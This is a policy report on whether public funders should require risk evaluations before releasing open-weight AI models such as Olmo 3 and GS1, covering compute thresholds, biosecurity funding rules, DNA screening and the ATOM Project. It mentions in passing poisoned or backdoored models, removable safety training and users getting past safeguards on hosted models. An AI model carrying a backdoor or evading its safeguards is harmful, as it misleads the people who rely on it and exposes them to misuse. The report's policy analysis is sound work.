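Olmo 3 32B uses all 32 billion of its parameters for every token, and Ai2's pretraining mix contains roughly 6 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 32 billion × 6 trillion, or about 1.2 × 10^24 operations. Trinity Large has about 400 billion parameters, but it is a mixture-of-experts model that uses only about 13 billion of them for each token. Arcee trained it on about 17 trillion tokens, so the estimate is 6 × 13 billion × 17 trillion, or about 1.3 × 10^24 operations.

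| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations | Share of 10^25 | Share of 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10^24 | 12% | 1.2% |
| Trinity Large | 13 billion | 17 trillion | 1.3 × 10^24 | 13% | 1.3% |

Trinity has more than 12 times as many parameters as Olmo 3 but needed about the same amount of computing. Using its total parameter count in the formula would give about 4 × 10^25 and wrongly place it above the EU's systemic-risk threshold.

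The estimates leave out post-training, which can take substantial computation for models that learn to reason through reinforcement learning. The estimate for Olmo 3 can be checked against its hardware. Ai2 used 1,024 H100 chips for 56 days, and each chip can perform at most about 10^15 operations a second at the precision normally used for training. Running every chip at full speed the whole time would have totaled about 5 × 10^24 operations, half the EU threshold and a twentieth of California's. If the estimate were off by a factor of two or three, the same laws would apply.

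The same figures give a rough estimate of what OMAI could train later. Ai2 put the cost of the Olmo 3 run at $2.75 million. At the same cost per operation, a run of 10^25 operations would cost roughly $24 million, which the $152 million project could plausibly afford. A run of 10^26 would cost about $240 million, more than the project's entire budget. Newer chips will lower these costs, but the EU's systemic-risk rules are still much more likely than California's law to apply to an OMAI model before 2030.

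GS1 will probably be larger than either model. Arcee hasn't published how many of GS1's roughly one trillion parameters will be active at once. If the proportion is the same as in Trinity, about 33 billion would be active, and training on 17 trillion tokens would take around 3.3 × 10^24 operations. GS1 would need more than 50 trillion tokens, or a lot of reinforcement learning, to cross 10^25 operations. GS1, DOE's flagship open model, could therefore be released without triggering the EU's evaluation duties or any of California's.

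Compute is also an imperfect guide to danger. Trinity's reasoning version nearly matched a leading closed model on one test of agents. Developers can also train a small model on a larger one's answers, which transfers some of the larger model's ability with much less computing. Developers can check whether they fall under a compute threshold before training starts, but the threshold will miss an efficient model that is unusually good at one dangerous task. GS1's builders are aiming for that kind of efficiency in science, using training material that few other developers can get.

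## Where have public funders attached misuse or release conditions?

American agencies have attached misuse conditions to research money for more than a decade, mainly in biology. Under one set of rules, a scientist could not start certain experiments until the funding agency had approved a plan for limiting the risks. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main federal funder of medical research, also stops some scientists from sharing the weights of models they have trained, though it does so to protect privacy. None of these rules seems to cover a general-purpose language model such as Olmo 3 or GS1. But they work through award terms and data agreements, which NSF and DOE could also use for AI models.

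### Dangerous biology

In May 2024 OSTP merged three older policies on dual-use research in biology into the *United States Government Policy for Oversight of Dual Use Research of Concern* (2024). It covered work that agencies fund through grants, contracts, cooperative agreements and other transactions. NSF funds OMAI through a cooperative agreement, and DOE's published template for a Genesis Mission funding call is for an other transaction, so neither kind of agreement prevents an agency from attaching a misuse condition.

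OSTP defined two categories of research. Work with listed dangerous agents and toxins fell into Category 1 if experts would expect it to produce one of nine results, such as easier spread between hosts or resistance to drugs, and if someone could use the findings to cause harm with little or no modification. Category 2 was work likely to make a pathogen with pandemic potential more dangerous, or to revive an extinct one such as the 1918 influenza virus.

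The researcher made the initial assessment and flagged the project in the proposal. If the agency was considering funding it, a committee of at least five people at the researcher's institution checked the classification, weighed the risks against the benefits and drafted a plan to reduce the risks. The plan had to cover both the laboratory work and how the team would communicate its results. For Category 1, the funding agency reviewed the plan. Category 2 work went to a department-wide panel whose members came from offices independent of the one that might fund it. The panel had to find, among other things, that no safer method could answer the same question equally well.

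The experiments could not go ahead until the agency approved the plan. This hold point applied only to specific experiments, so a team could continue its other work while it waited. Agencies aimed to finish their reviews within 90 days. NSF's public terms for OMAI have no hold point. Adding one to an AI award could delay the publication of weights without interrupting training or salaries.

An institution that ignored the process risked losing federal money for the project and for its other life-science research. The threat to its other research probably did more to make institutions comply, since a university with hundreds of biology grants would not want to risk them all over one experiment.

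For computer models, OSTP offered only voluntary guidance. It encouraged institutions to oversee work on models that could directly enable the design of an enhanced pandemic pathogen or a new toxin, regardless of who funded the work. It also encouraged them to assess the model's benefits and risks, decide whether the research should happen and, where appropriate, plan how to share results and datasets responsibly. This is close to a risk evaluation before release, but the guidance might not have covered a general language model with extensive virology knowledge.

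The policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), which gave OSTP 120 days to revise or replace the policy. By then, research institutions had drawn up plans to comply, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. OSTP approved the replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), on 20 July 2026, more than ten months after the September 2025 deadline.

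The new policy bans federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research", meaning research that makes a biological agent more harmful, or harder to treat or detect, and that could seriously damage society. It replaces the old lists of agents with a general definition.

| | May 2024 policy | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Work covered | Listed agents and toxins; pathogens with pandemic potential | Any biological agent, if the work could lead to one of seven outcomes and serious harm; some research abroad |
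| What agencies may fund | Both categories, after review | Potentially dangerous work after review; nothing that meets the definition of dangerous |
| Who reviews | The institution's committee, then the agency or its department | The institution's committee, then one independent body that advises all agencies |
| Sanction | Loss of funding, possibly including other life-science work at the institution | Loss of funding and up to five years' ineligibility for life-science money |
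| Computer models | Voluntary oversight by institutions | No ban unless an "entity of concern" is involved; OSTP is to convene a group to monitor AI |

Enforcement is stricter too. Researchers must attest in writing whether their work meets the definitions, and the independent body may audit up to a quarter of the answers that say it does not each year. Researchers who find that a project may have become dangerous must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. Every federal life-science award is to include a term that makes compliance material to the government's decision to pay. That wording comes from the False Claims Act, which lets the government recover up to three times its losses from anyone who knowingly obtains federal money through a false statement. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects* lists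 liability under the act among the risks for institutions.

These penalties would suit a release condition for open-weight models better than the tools NSF has described for OMAI. A developer that expects to need federal money again has reason to avoid losing it for five years. That threat would matter more to Ai2, which depends on NSF for much of OMAI, than to a company like Arcee, which could raise private money instead. False-claims liability would matter to both if the award required them to certify that they had completed a risk evaluation.

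The 2026 policy is weaker than its predecessor on computer models. It covers proposals that include plans to create a dangerous agent designed on a computer, but it does not prohibit the design work or the software development unless an entity of concern takes part. These entities are countries, institutions or individuals that the government will put on a list. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that OSTP will instead convene an interagency group to monitor where biology and AI meet. The new policy omits the 2024 advice that institutions should assess risky models before sharing them.

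The case for regulating only the laboratory stage is reasonable, but weaker for models with public weights. A design on a computer cannot infect anyone, an agency can inspect a laboratory more easily than software, and broad limits on computational biology would restrict a lot of useful work. But a federally funded team could train and publish a model that designs dangerous agents, and someone without federal funding could then do the laboratory work. The team would not have broken the ban, and the policy would not apply to the other person. The government's definition of serious harm includes an "information hazard", so OSTP accepted that publishing knowledge can be dangerous.

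It is unclear how the policy applies to OMAI. The policy's definition of life-science research includes bioinformatics, and OMAI's first uses include predicting what proteins do. NSF might therefore add the new certification to the award, even though the ban would not apply to the models.

The new system may not be working yet. According to NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), agencies had 90 days, until mid-October, to set up the independent body and 120 days, until mid-November, to publish their own guidance. Another part of the policy gives them 180 days for the guidance, until mid-January 2027. Projects that NIH has flagged as potentially dangerous remain on hold until the agency has its own rules.

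### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A second set of biological conditions covers where researchers buy DNA. Companies make DNA from sequences that customers send them, and some laboratories make their own with benchtop machines. A supplier that screens its orders compares each sequence with those of known pathogens and checks who the customer is. Because the supplier does this at the time of sale, the buyer does not have to understand the risk.

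The government tried to make this a funding condition before the AI Action Plan recommended it. In April 2024, OSTP issued a framework that required recipients of federal life-science funding to buy only from screened suppliers, according to *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*, a page from the US health department's Administration for Strategic Preparedness and Response. The May 2025 executive order gave OSTP 90 days to revise or replace the framework and told agencies to ensure that purchases went through compliant suppliers. The new policy came out on 5 November 2026, about 15 months after that deadline.

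*美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026) summarises a report in *Science* that federally funded researchers must buy synthetic DNA and benchtop machines from government-approved suppliers, which must verify their customers and screen their orders. The requirement will take effect in stages over 340 days, so it should be fully in force by October 2027. The article describes the earlier rules as voluntary, but the 2024 framework had already set the condition on paper. The executive order sent that framework back for revision before it had much effect.

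Biosecurity experts welcomed the policy but pointed out gaps. Drew Endy of Stanford University called the move from voluntary to verified screening real progress. Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology noted that suppliers have to screen only sequences of 50 base pairs or more, so an attacker could order many shorter pieces from several companies and join them. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University worried about the benchtop machines that laboratories already own, because the policy encourages manufacturers to buy them back but doesn't require them to. NIST must do much of the work in a short time, and Endy is not sure it will get the money.

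The policy also covers only people with federal funding. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, a post by the security nonprofit Nuclear Threat Initiative, argues that Congress could close this gap with text that already exists. One candidate is the Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act, which Senator Tom Cotton introduced in January 2026. The bill would have the Commerce Department require suppliers to screen all orders and customers, according to Mondaq's *Senate Bill Would Establish Federal Biotechnology Security Framework*.

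A funding condition can still affect people it does not bind. Esvelt hopes suppliers will screen every customer once they have to screen federally funded ones. Hopkins (2026) similarly argues in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* that foreign suppliers may adopt American rules without a treaty if they want access to the American market, and she recommends using federal purchasing requirements to encourage this. The effect would probably be weaker for AI models. A DNA company sells to funded and unfunded customers through the same ordering system, so it is simpler to screen everyone, but Meta would have no such reason to copy a test that NSF required of Ai2.

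In June 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and others signed an open letter asking lawmakers to make screening and record-keeping mandatory for online DNA orders, Nextgov reported. They argued that AI could erode the knowledge barriers that have kept biological weapons out of the wrong hands. Screening is especially useful against misuse of open-weight models because it works even after an attacker has removed a model's refusals. But it protects only against attacks that need synthetic DNA. Someone using a model to write malware doesn't need to order anything from a supplier that could screen them, and Gronvall points out that a pathogen can also be modified without ordering its DNA.

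### NIH's limit on sharing model weights

NIH has the clearest American rule on releasing model weights. It restricts its repositories of human genetic data to approved researchers, because a genome can reveal a person's identity and health risks. To use this "controlled-access" data, a researcher submits a request naming the people who will work with it and accepts an agreement called a Data Use Certification. The agreement prohibits sharing the data, or anything that counts as a derivative of it, with anyone else without NIH's written approval.

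NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (March 2025) announced that NIH would treat generative AI models trained on human genomic data obtained under its access agreements, including the models' parameters, as derivatives of that data. Researchers may therefore share such a model only with collaborators whom NIH has also approved, and they may not keep it after the project closes, though they can ask to renew the project. Publishing the weights would break the agreement. NIH imposed these limits by interpreting a term that researchers had already accepted, so it did not need a new law or a new type of contract.

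The reason is privacy. NIH's *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025), published two months later, explains that a model may memorise parts of its training data and leak them. NIH was also concerned about attacks that reveal whether a particular person's record was in the training data. As with misuse, the harm would be permanent once the weights were public.

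NIH calls the restriction a temporary pause while it works out how researchers can share these models safely. It collected comments until July 2025, including on techniques that reduce memorisation. In a Federal Register notice that December, NIH (2025) proposed common rules for all its controlled-access data and changes to the genomic policy behind the restriction. Until guidance on sharing models is final, researchers have no test they can pass to get permission to publish their models. Without such a test, a condition aimed at misuse would ban open-weight models.

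A restriction attached to data access, like NIH's, would suit DOE better than an ordinary grant condition, because DOE's public contribution to GS1 is data and staff time. NIH's restriction applies even if someone else pays for the training. DOE could write into its data agreements that weights trained on laboratory material are a derivative, and that Arcee may publish them only after DOE has received the results of a risk evaluation. DOE would have to set these terms before handing over the data. It would also have to decide whether a small amount of laboratory text in a training set of trillions of words should let it restrict the release of the whole model. NIH's notice sets no minimum share.

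The NIH rule could also keep some data out of publicly funded open models. Under the current notice, Ai2 or Arcee could not publish the weights of a model trained on controlled-access genomes. A developer that has promised open weights has to leave that data out or wait for new guidance.

### What NSF asks of open-source projects

NSF's *Pathways to Enable Secure Open-Source Ecosystems*, a 2026 call for proposals worth about $40 million, requires applicants who build open-source machine-learning models to analyse risk and plan for secure releases. It supports the communities and organisations that maintain open-source products, which it lists as including machine-learning models, software, hardware and data platforms. Nonprofit research laboratories can apply, so Ai2 is probably eligible.

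| Track | Purpose | Maximum award | What applicants must address on risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Planning an organisation around an existing product | $300,000 for up to one year | Expected security, safety and privacy risks; options for quality checks and secure releases |
| 2 | Establishing or expanding the organisation | $1.5 million for up to two years | Major risks, with a plan that covers access, secure changes and releases, and fixing vulnerabilities |
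| 3 | Making an existing product safer | $1.5 million for up to two years | Specific vulnerabilities, known attacks, past incidents, yearly milestones and measures of success |

Reviewers of proposals in the second and third tracks must also check whether the team has clear procedures for testing and securing new contributions. Third-track teams need letters from users explaining why the vulnerabilities matter.

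The call is mainly about attacks on the product and its users. NSF's examples are flaws in code, weak links in the supply chain, dishonest insiders and "poisoned" models, which someone has tampered with so that they misbehave. A secure release here is one that users can trust to be what the developer intended. A model that gives accurate help with a pathogen could therefore pass every check, as long as nobody has tampered with it.

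NSF uses the word "safety" without defining it, so an applicant could ask NSF to fund tests of a model for dangerous capabilities. The call does not require such tests or make a release depend on their results. Still, NSF asks for more in this call than it did in the 2023 call under which OMAI won its award. NSF could add a line to a section it has written before, asking the next applicant for a large model award to cover misuse.

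### Publicly funded models abroad

Other governments also fund open models. Their public requirements mostly cover openness, legal compliance, languages or performance, and the governments seem to leave testing for dangerous capabilities largely to the developers.

Switzerland has come closest to having a public body evaluate a model before releasing it. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, developed Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, which supplied the computing. They published the first versions, with 8 and 70 billion parameters, in September 2025 under Apache 2.0. The developers documented the training data and set out to comply with Swiss data protection and copyright law and the EU's transparency rules. They removed material from websites that had opted out of AI crawlers, including material collected before the opt-out, and used a training method that makes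 the model less likely to repeat its sources word for word.

Apertus 1.5's developers appear to have set the rules for its pre-release review themselves, and no funder is publicly known to have required a review. But the people who decide whether Apertus is safe to publish work for public institutions. In the United States, Arcee will release a model built with DOE's help, and Ai2 is a private nonprofit, so a similar public check would have to be written into an agreement.

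The European Union supports OpenEuroLLM, a three-year project that began in February 2025. Charles University in Prague coordinates about 20 universities, companies and computing centres. The budget is €37.4 million, including €20.6 million from the EU's Digital Europe Programme. The partners have promised to publish their models, software, data and evaluations, cover the EU's official languages, and comply with EU law. Their early releases were small reference models, mainly for research, which carry little risk of their own.

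The funder can rely partly on legislation here, because the EU AI Act would require the project to evaluate any model large enough to count as a systemic risk, whatever the funding agreement contains. The project's budget makes such a model unlikely unless the partners get a lot of free time on public supercomputers, so the strictest duties may never apply. In that case, the compliance the project promises mainly concerns copyright, personal data and documentation.

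South Korea has imposed the most demanding conditions, though their purpose was to make its national models competitive. In August 2025 its science ministry chose five teams, led by Naver Cloud, SK Telecom, LG AI Research, Upstage and NC AI, to build models with at least 95 percent of the performance of leading foreign ones. It offered the teams computing chips, data and help with hiring. It planned to evaluate them about every six months and drop the weakest, and it expected them to share their models openly.

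In January 2026 the ministry carried out the threat and dropped Naver Cloud and NC AI after an evaluation that combined benchmark scores with the opinions of experts and users. It dropped Naver because it decided the company had broken the rule on originality, not because of its scores. The programme required teams to train their own models from scratch, and Naver had used an image-processing component with weights from Alibaba's Qwen.

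The Korean programme therefore already has what a safety condition would need: regular evaluations, outside experts, a rule about how teams build their models, and a funder willing to remove a large company for breaking that rule. The ministry could add a test for dangerous capabilities to each round, so that a team that failed would lose its chips before training a larger model. That would work better than NSF's yearly reports because the evaluation comes before the next batch of support. The ministry would still need a separate rule on release, since a team can publish its weights between rounds.

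## What does the ATOM Project ask for, and what does it say about risk?

The ATOM (American Truly Open Models) Project is a campaign for the United States to build stronger open AI models. It asks companies, philanthropies and government agencies to supply the computing power and to direct developers to release the results openly. The launch text sets no other release condition, proposes no risk evaluation and doesn't discuss misuse. The project's founder, Nathan Lambert, has written about misuse elsewhere, briefly in 2025 and at more length in 2026.

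### From "American DeepSeek" to ATOM

Lambert was a researcher at Ai2 when he published *The American DeepSeek Project* in his newsletter on 4 July 2025. By his account, the Chinese company DeepSeek was the first since ChatGPT's launch to release a permissively licensed open model at the frontier of performance. He wanted a fully open American model as large as DeepSeek's V3 and R1 within two years. It would give people models as good as those of 2025, along with the data, code and training logs, but would not have to match the best models of 2027. He hoped to do the work at Ai2 but thought Ai2 could not do it alone. According to TBPN Digest's *Nathan Lambert* (2025), a third-party summary of an interview that month, he presented public spending on computing as cheap insurance against Chinese dominance of AI.

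A month later Lambert renamed the idea in *Towards American Truly Open Models*. He called it a "community movement" and wrote that he was not raising money or starting an organisation. Supporters could sign a statement on the project's website. Slashdot's *Initiative Seeks AI Lab to Build 'American Truly Open Models' (ATOM)*, which quotes the Washington Post, reported that more than a dozen industry figures had signed at the launch, including Clement Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer. Lambert was acting in a personal capacity, not for Ai2.

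By December 2025, The ATOM Project's site listed 15 notable signatories, including the Stanford professors Percy Liang and Christopher Manning, and Miles Brundage, who used to lead policy research at OpenAI. Some signatories had a direct interest in the cause. Ali Farhadi was chief executive of Ai2, Oleksii Kuchaiev is a research director at Nvidia, and Vincent Weisser runs Prime Intellect, which the site credits alongside Arcee for the Trinity models.

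ObserveNow's *U.S. Launches ATOM Project to Reassert Global Leadership in Open-Source AI* claimed that the United States had "officially launched" ATOM and called it a government-supported push, but Lambert's own texts describe no government role. The Washington Post came closer when it wrote that ATOM aimed to create a laboratory, though Lambert had no laboratory himself and was urging others to fund one.

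ATOM also has no formal connection with OMAI. The OMAI award began 11 days after the campaign's launch, but Ai2 had submitted its full proposal in 2023, so the campaign can't have been the reason NSF chose the project.

### The argument and the price

Lambert argues that most researchers can't train a large model, so they study and modify models that others have published. A country whose models become the usual starting point therefore gains influence over new methods and products, as the United States did when Meta's Llama models were the default.

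Lambert wrote that by August 2025, at least five Chinese laboratories were releasing open models as good as or better than the best American one. The ten highest-ranked open models on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers, were all Chinese. Models adapted from Alibaba's Qwen made up more than 40 percent of new language models on Hugging Face each month, while the share adapted from Llama had fallen from almost 50 percent to 15 percent in about a year.

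He also gave security reasons to prefer American models, saying that Chinese ones might contain backdoors, write insecure code or censor their answers. In July he had conceded that deliberate sabotage was very unlikely in the near future, but argued that nobody could ever rule it out. Arcee makes a similar case for GS1 by stressing provenance.

He proposed concentrating computing power, because he thought dividing the money among many small projects would not work. The strongest open models of 2025 had 200 billion parameters or more, and he estimated that a laboratory needed at least 10,000 leading GPUs, the chips that train AI models, to build models of that size while trying out new ideas. He considered the federal NAIRR pilot useful for widening access but insufficient for breakthrough models. The launch text recommended "at least one lab" on this scale, and a later version of the website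 recommended "multiple labs".

In November 2025, the campaign added a list to its site that complicates its diagnosis. It acknowledged that the United States had about as many laboratories releasing good models as China, roughly 20 each, though the American ones often released smaller models under stricter licences. It named Ai2, Nvidia, Arcee and Reflection as the four American developers to watch most closely. All four take part in, or help pay for, the federal projects and partnerships in this field.

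In July 2025 Lambert estimated the cost at $100 million to $500 million over two years, mostly for computing. In August he told the Washington Post that access to 10,000 advanced GPUs would cost at least $100 million. The $152 million for OMAI is within the July range, but it is spread over five years, or about $30 million a year. Lambert's July estimate works out to $50 million to $250 million a year.

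Ai2's figures for Olmo 3 show how far such sums go. At $2.75 million for 1,024 chips over 56 days, each chip cost about $2 an hour:

10,000 chips × 8,760 hours in a year × $2 ≈ $175 million a year

At that price, $100 million would rent 10,000 chips for about seven months. OMAI's budget would rent about 1,700 chips for five years if none of it went to salaries. OMAI's newer chips do more work per hour, so this comparison somewhat understates its capacity, but OMAI is still much smaller than the laboratory ATOM wants.

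Arcee's experience suggests that strong open models can cost far less. The company says its Trinity effort, which produced four models in about six months, cost about $20 million in total. That figure covers salaries, data and storage as well as computing, so it is more complete than the widely quoted $5 million for DeepSeek V3, which Lambert calls misleading about what it takes to develop such models.

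### What the ATOM Report measured

*The ATOM Report* (April 2026) tests the campaign's claims about adoption. It covers about 1,500 of the main open language models and combines Hugging Face downloads, the number of models derived from each one, performance scores, and traffic on OpenRouter, a service through which customers send requests to many models. Hugging Face and OpenRouter supplied some of the data privately, so outsiders can't fully reproduce the results.

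Chinese models overtook American ones in the summer of 2025 and then extended their lead. By March 2026 they had about 1.15 billion cumulative downloads, compared with 723 million for American models. Qwen alone had 942 million. Ai2's models had 14.8 million downloads counted from August 2025, behind Nvidia's 30.7 million. Qwen's number appears to be a lifetime total, so its lead over Ai2 in the same months must be smaller.

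Download counts exaggerate the use of small models, because these are cheap to run and developers' automated tests fetch them repeatedly. A model with 1.5 billion parameters routinely gets 10 to 50 times as many downloads as one with 400 billion. *The ATOM Report* corrects for this with a Relative Adoption Metric, or RAM, which compares a model only with others of similar size and age:

RAM(m, t) = D(m, t) / C₁₀(b, t)

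Here D is the number of downloads of model m in the first t days after release. C₁₀ is the number the tenth most downloaded model in the same size group, b, had reached at the same age. A score above 1 means the new model is ahead of that tenth-place mark. For example, the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 had 166,000 downloads after a week, when the mark for its group was about 24,000, so its score was about 7. Comparing with tenth place instead of the average keeps one extremely popular model from lowering every other model's score.

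On this measure some American models did very well. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b scored about 20 after 180 days, and Nvidia's Nemotron Super 120B scored about 11 after 60. The most downloaded model in each size group, as of 23 May 2026, also gives a more mixed picture than the national totals:

| Parameters | Most downloaded model | Developer's country | Downloads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 billion | Qwen3-0.6B | China | 108 million |
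| 1–5 billion | Qwen3-VL-2B-Instruct | China | 206.8 million |
| 7–9 billion | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | United States | 152.4 million |
| 10–50 billion | gpt-oss-20b | United States | 68.3 million |
| 50–100 billion | Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct | United States | 21.6 million |
| 100–250 billion | gpt-oss-120b | United States | 37.8 million |
| Over 250 billion | DeepSeek-R1 | China | 24.8 million |

American models led four of the seven groups, but two of those were Llama models from 2024. In the largest group, where ATOM wants new American laboratories to compete, eight of the ten most downloaded models were Chinese and the other two were Meta's. No model from Ai2 or Arcee made the top ten in any group.

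Downloads also don't measure use. Meta still had the second-highest download total in the spring of 2026, but its share of OpenRouter's traffic had fallen from 37.4 percent in January 2025 to zero by that August. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash reached 27.2 percent of the traffic within about a month of its release. Neither measure shows what people do with the models.

*The ATOM Report* makes no policy recommendations and doesn't compare the models' safety tests. Its data could help a funder judge marginal risk, meaning the risk a new model adds to that of models already available. If people have already downloaded a strong Chinese model millions of times, an American model of the same ability adds little risk. But Lambert wants American open models to be the best in the world. If the campaign succeeded, its laboratories would sometimes release models with abilities that no other open model had,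 so they could not argue that equally capable ones were already available.

### What Lambert has written about misuse

The 2025 essay on an American DeepSeek has one short passage on risk. Lambert wrote that "we need new systems to mitigate misuse" and that corporations should not be solely responsible for controlling it. He compared limiting AI to a few trusted holders with controlling nuclear weapons, which in his view did not really work, and he thought AI progress was far harder to monitor. He concluded that society should prepare for AI to be everywhere. His judgment of nuclear control is harsh, since only nine countries are thought to have the weapons eight decades after the first test. His point about monitoring is stronger, because copying a model file doesn't require a material like uranium. He did not describe the new systems or suggest testing a model before release.

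The ATOM launch text contains even less about risk. It praises the AI Action Plan for recognising that the benefits of innovation far outweigh "the current measured risks", without naming the risks or who measured them. It also recommends having several laboratories to "de-risk" the training of models, using "risk" as NSF does, to mean the chance that the project fails. The text takes no position on risk evaluations, so signing it did not imply opposition to them.

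Lambert went further in April 2026, after Anthropic announced its Mythos model. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* he argued against a general ban on open models, but accepted that cyberattacks might be a "red line" that makes releasing them above some level of ability "morally grey". He called the 6 to 18 months that open models take to match closed ones a blessing, because the delay gives people time to watch for dangers. He also doubted that many attackers could run such a model, guessing that it would need around 100 GPUs at about $10,000 a day. That cost would stop a teenager, but probably not a criminal gang expecting a large ransom.

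Lambert ended by asking researchers to measure hacking ability in open and closed models and to find out independently how much Mythos affects security. If open models are keeping up and defences are weak, he wanted to know how to monitor their abilities in narrow fields and, "if needed, try to regulate" them. A risk evaluation of the kind missing from the public terms of OMAI and GS1 would help to measure hacking ability, but he did not propose making one a condition of public funding.

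By July 2026 Lambert expected the government to ban or indefinitely delay the strongest open models within six months. In *6 months to live for open models*, Lambert (2026) argued that a ban in one country would fail because people could still get the weights from another. He thought only a worldwide agreement could set a ceiling, and that such an agreement was a long way off. He quoted a press account of a June meeting at which a representative of Reflection asked for open models to be exempt from the federal testing framework on the basis of their capabilities. According to later press reports, officials exempted American open models altogether in August. No ban had followed by early December.

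### A critic and the reply

Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* presents a case against open weights in general, not against ATOM specifically. The argument is that no developer can permanently prevent an open-weight model from helping terrorists or turning on people, because anyone can undo its safety training.

Lambert gives two replies. The first is that restrictions on closed models also fail. People gained unauthorised access to Mythos during its most restricted trial, and users keep finding ways past the safeguards on hosted models. The second is that the builders of the best open models also assess risk. Transformer's *Can open-weight models ever be safe?* casts doubt on this, noting that DeepSeek and Alibaba had released strong models without presenting evaluations comparable to those of an earlier developer. Without a common standard, outsiders have to rely on each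 company's own claims about risk.

His argument against bans is better than either reply, but it does not apply to a funding condition. If NSF asked Ai2 to test a model before publishing it, American researchers could still use Chinese weights. The condition would affect only publicly funded models.

The dispute is now also about motives. Lambert accused Anthropic of seeking "regulatory capture", meaning rules that protect its own business, by campaigning against Chinese developers that train on its models' answers. Anthropic has stated that it never advocated a ban on open-weight models, and calls those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". That position requires someone to test models for dangerous capabilities. Artzi (2026) complained in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that self-interest on every side was hiding the difficult parts of the debate.

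Lambert, the founder of ATOM, has interests of his own. He used to work for Ai2, which OMAI's critics would want NSF to question, and announced his departure in *Farewell Ai2*. If PulseAugur's *AI Analyst Nathan Lambert Reframes Blog for Open Science Mission*, a machine-written summary of one of his posts, is right, he has also disclosed that he advises Arcee, which is building GS1 for DOE.

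## Should public money come with a risk evaluation?

A testing requirement makes most sense for a publicly funded model that might lead the open field or was trained on data no other developer has. Neither applies to Olmo 3 or to Trinity, which Arcee built with private money. Anyone can already download stronger Chinese models, so a full risk evaluation of Olmo 3 or Trinity would probably not have changed the decision to publish. An evaluation could change that decision for GS1, but DOE can't know until somebody tests the model.

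### Arguments for a condition

Publishing weights is permanent, and the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) treats that as a serious problem when a model has dangerous abilities. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026), AISI calls the resulting risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". AISI is writing about open weights in general and does not recommend conditions on grants.

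Lambert replies that closed models leak and that people get past their safeguards too. That is true, but the company behind a closed model can still block a workaround once it learns of it. A better reply is that permanence matters only if the model can do something dangerous that other free models can't. Even then, a funder should allow for old weights becoming more useful to attackers as people find better ways to fine-tune them and connect them to tools. AISI thinks its own tests slightly underestimated open models because it made no special effort to get the most out of them.

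Another argument for requiring an evaluation is that if somebody uses an NSF-funded model to attack a hospital, taxpayers have paid for the tool and also bear the damage. Nobody prominent seems to have made this argument about OMAI or GS1, but the federal policies on dangerous biology follow a similar logic, since they mainly restrict what the government will fund. An opponent can answer that a model is equally dangerous whoever paid for it, but funding affects which models exist, so NSF and Nvidia share some responsibility for what the OMAI team publishes.

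The most practical argument for making a risk evaluation a condition of funding is that an agency can act without Congress, as NIH did with model weights. To avoid an open-ended pause like NIH's, NSF would need to say what a developer must do and how long the agency may take to respond. A later administration could also drop the condition without Congress, and the current one has reportedly exempted American open-weight models even from voluntary testing.

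### Arguments against a condition

The best argument against requiring a risk evaluation is marginal risk, meaning the risk a model adds beyond what existing models already pose. Reflection built the idea into its safety framework, and Lambert relies on a version of it when he says that a ban in one country would fail. Someone planning an attack will use the most capable model they can get. If a stronger model is already free, a weaker new one doesn't help them, so the developer can publish it whatever a test finds. NSF would then be paying for an evaluation that could not affect the decision to publish.

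The marginal risk argument depends on someone comparing the new model with existing ones. For a model that trails far behind on general benchmarks, a few cheap tests may be enough. The argument is therefore a good reason to keep the evaluation small, but not to skip it.

Testing can also burden a small laboratory. No developer appears to have complained publicly about this in connection with OMAI or GS1, but it would be understandable if Arcee did, since it has little money or time to spare.

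Computing is a minor part of the cost of a risk evaluation. AISI estimates that one long attempt at a simulated network attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. Experts who design tests and interpret the results cost far more, and a startup may not employ any. But the developer doesn't have to do the work itself. To evaluate GLM-5.2, CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers. If a public body did the same for Arcee before a release, the main burden on Arcee would be the delay.

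Ai2 and Reflection both argue that openness makes AI safer because outsiders can study the models. AISI partly agrees, and its Model Transparency team does some research that requires access to weights. A condition that delayed a release by a few weeks would hinder such research only a little. It would hinder research more if an evaluation went badly and the developer withheld the weights, since researchers would then need special access to the model they most needed to understand. A funder could reduce this problem by letting vetted researchers use the withheld model.

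A grant term also binds only the organisation that signs it, an objection the Nuclear Threat Initiative raised about DNA screening. Federal rules on dangerous biology have the same limit, but successive administrations have kept some form of them.

The limit matters most when a developer can do without the support. Reflection rents its own computing, and Arcee could also look for private money. If a condition burdens a company more than the support helps it, the company can decline and publish a similar model untested. DOE can set more demanding conditions than a funder that offers only cash, because an investor can't give Arcee logs from national laboratories or their scientists' time.

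### How far open models trail closed ones

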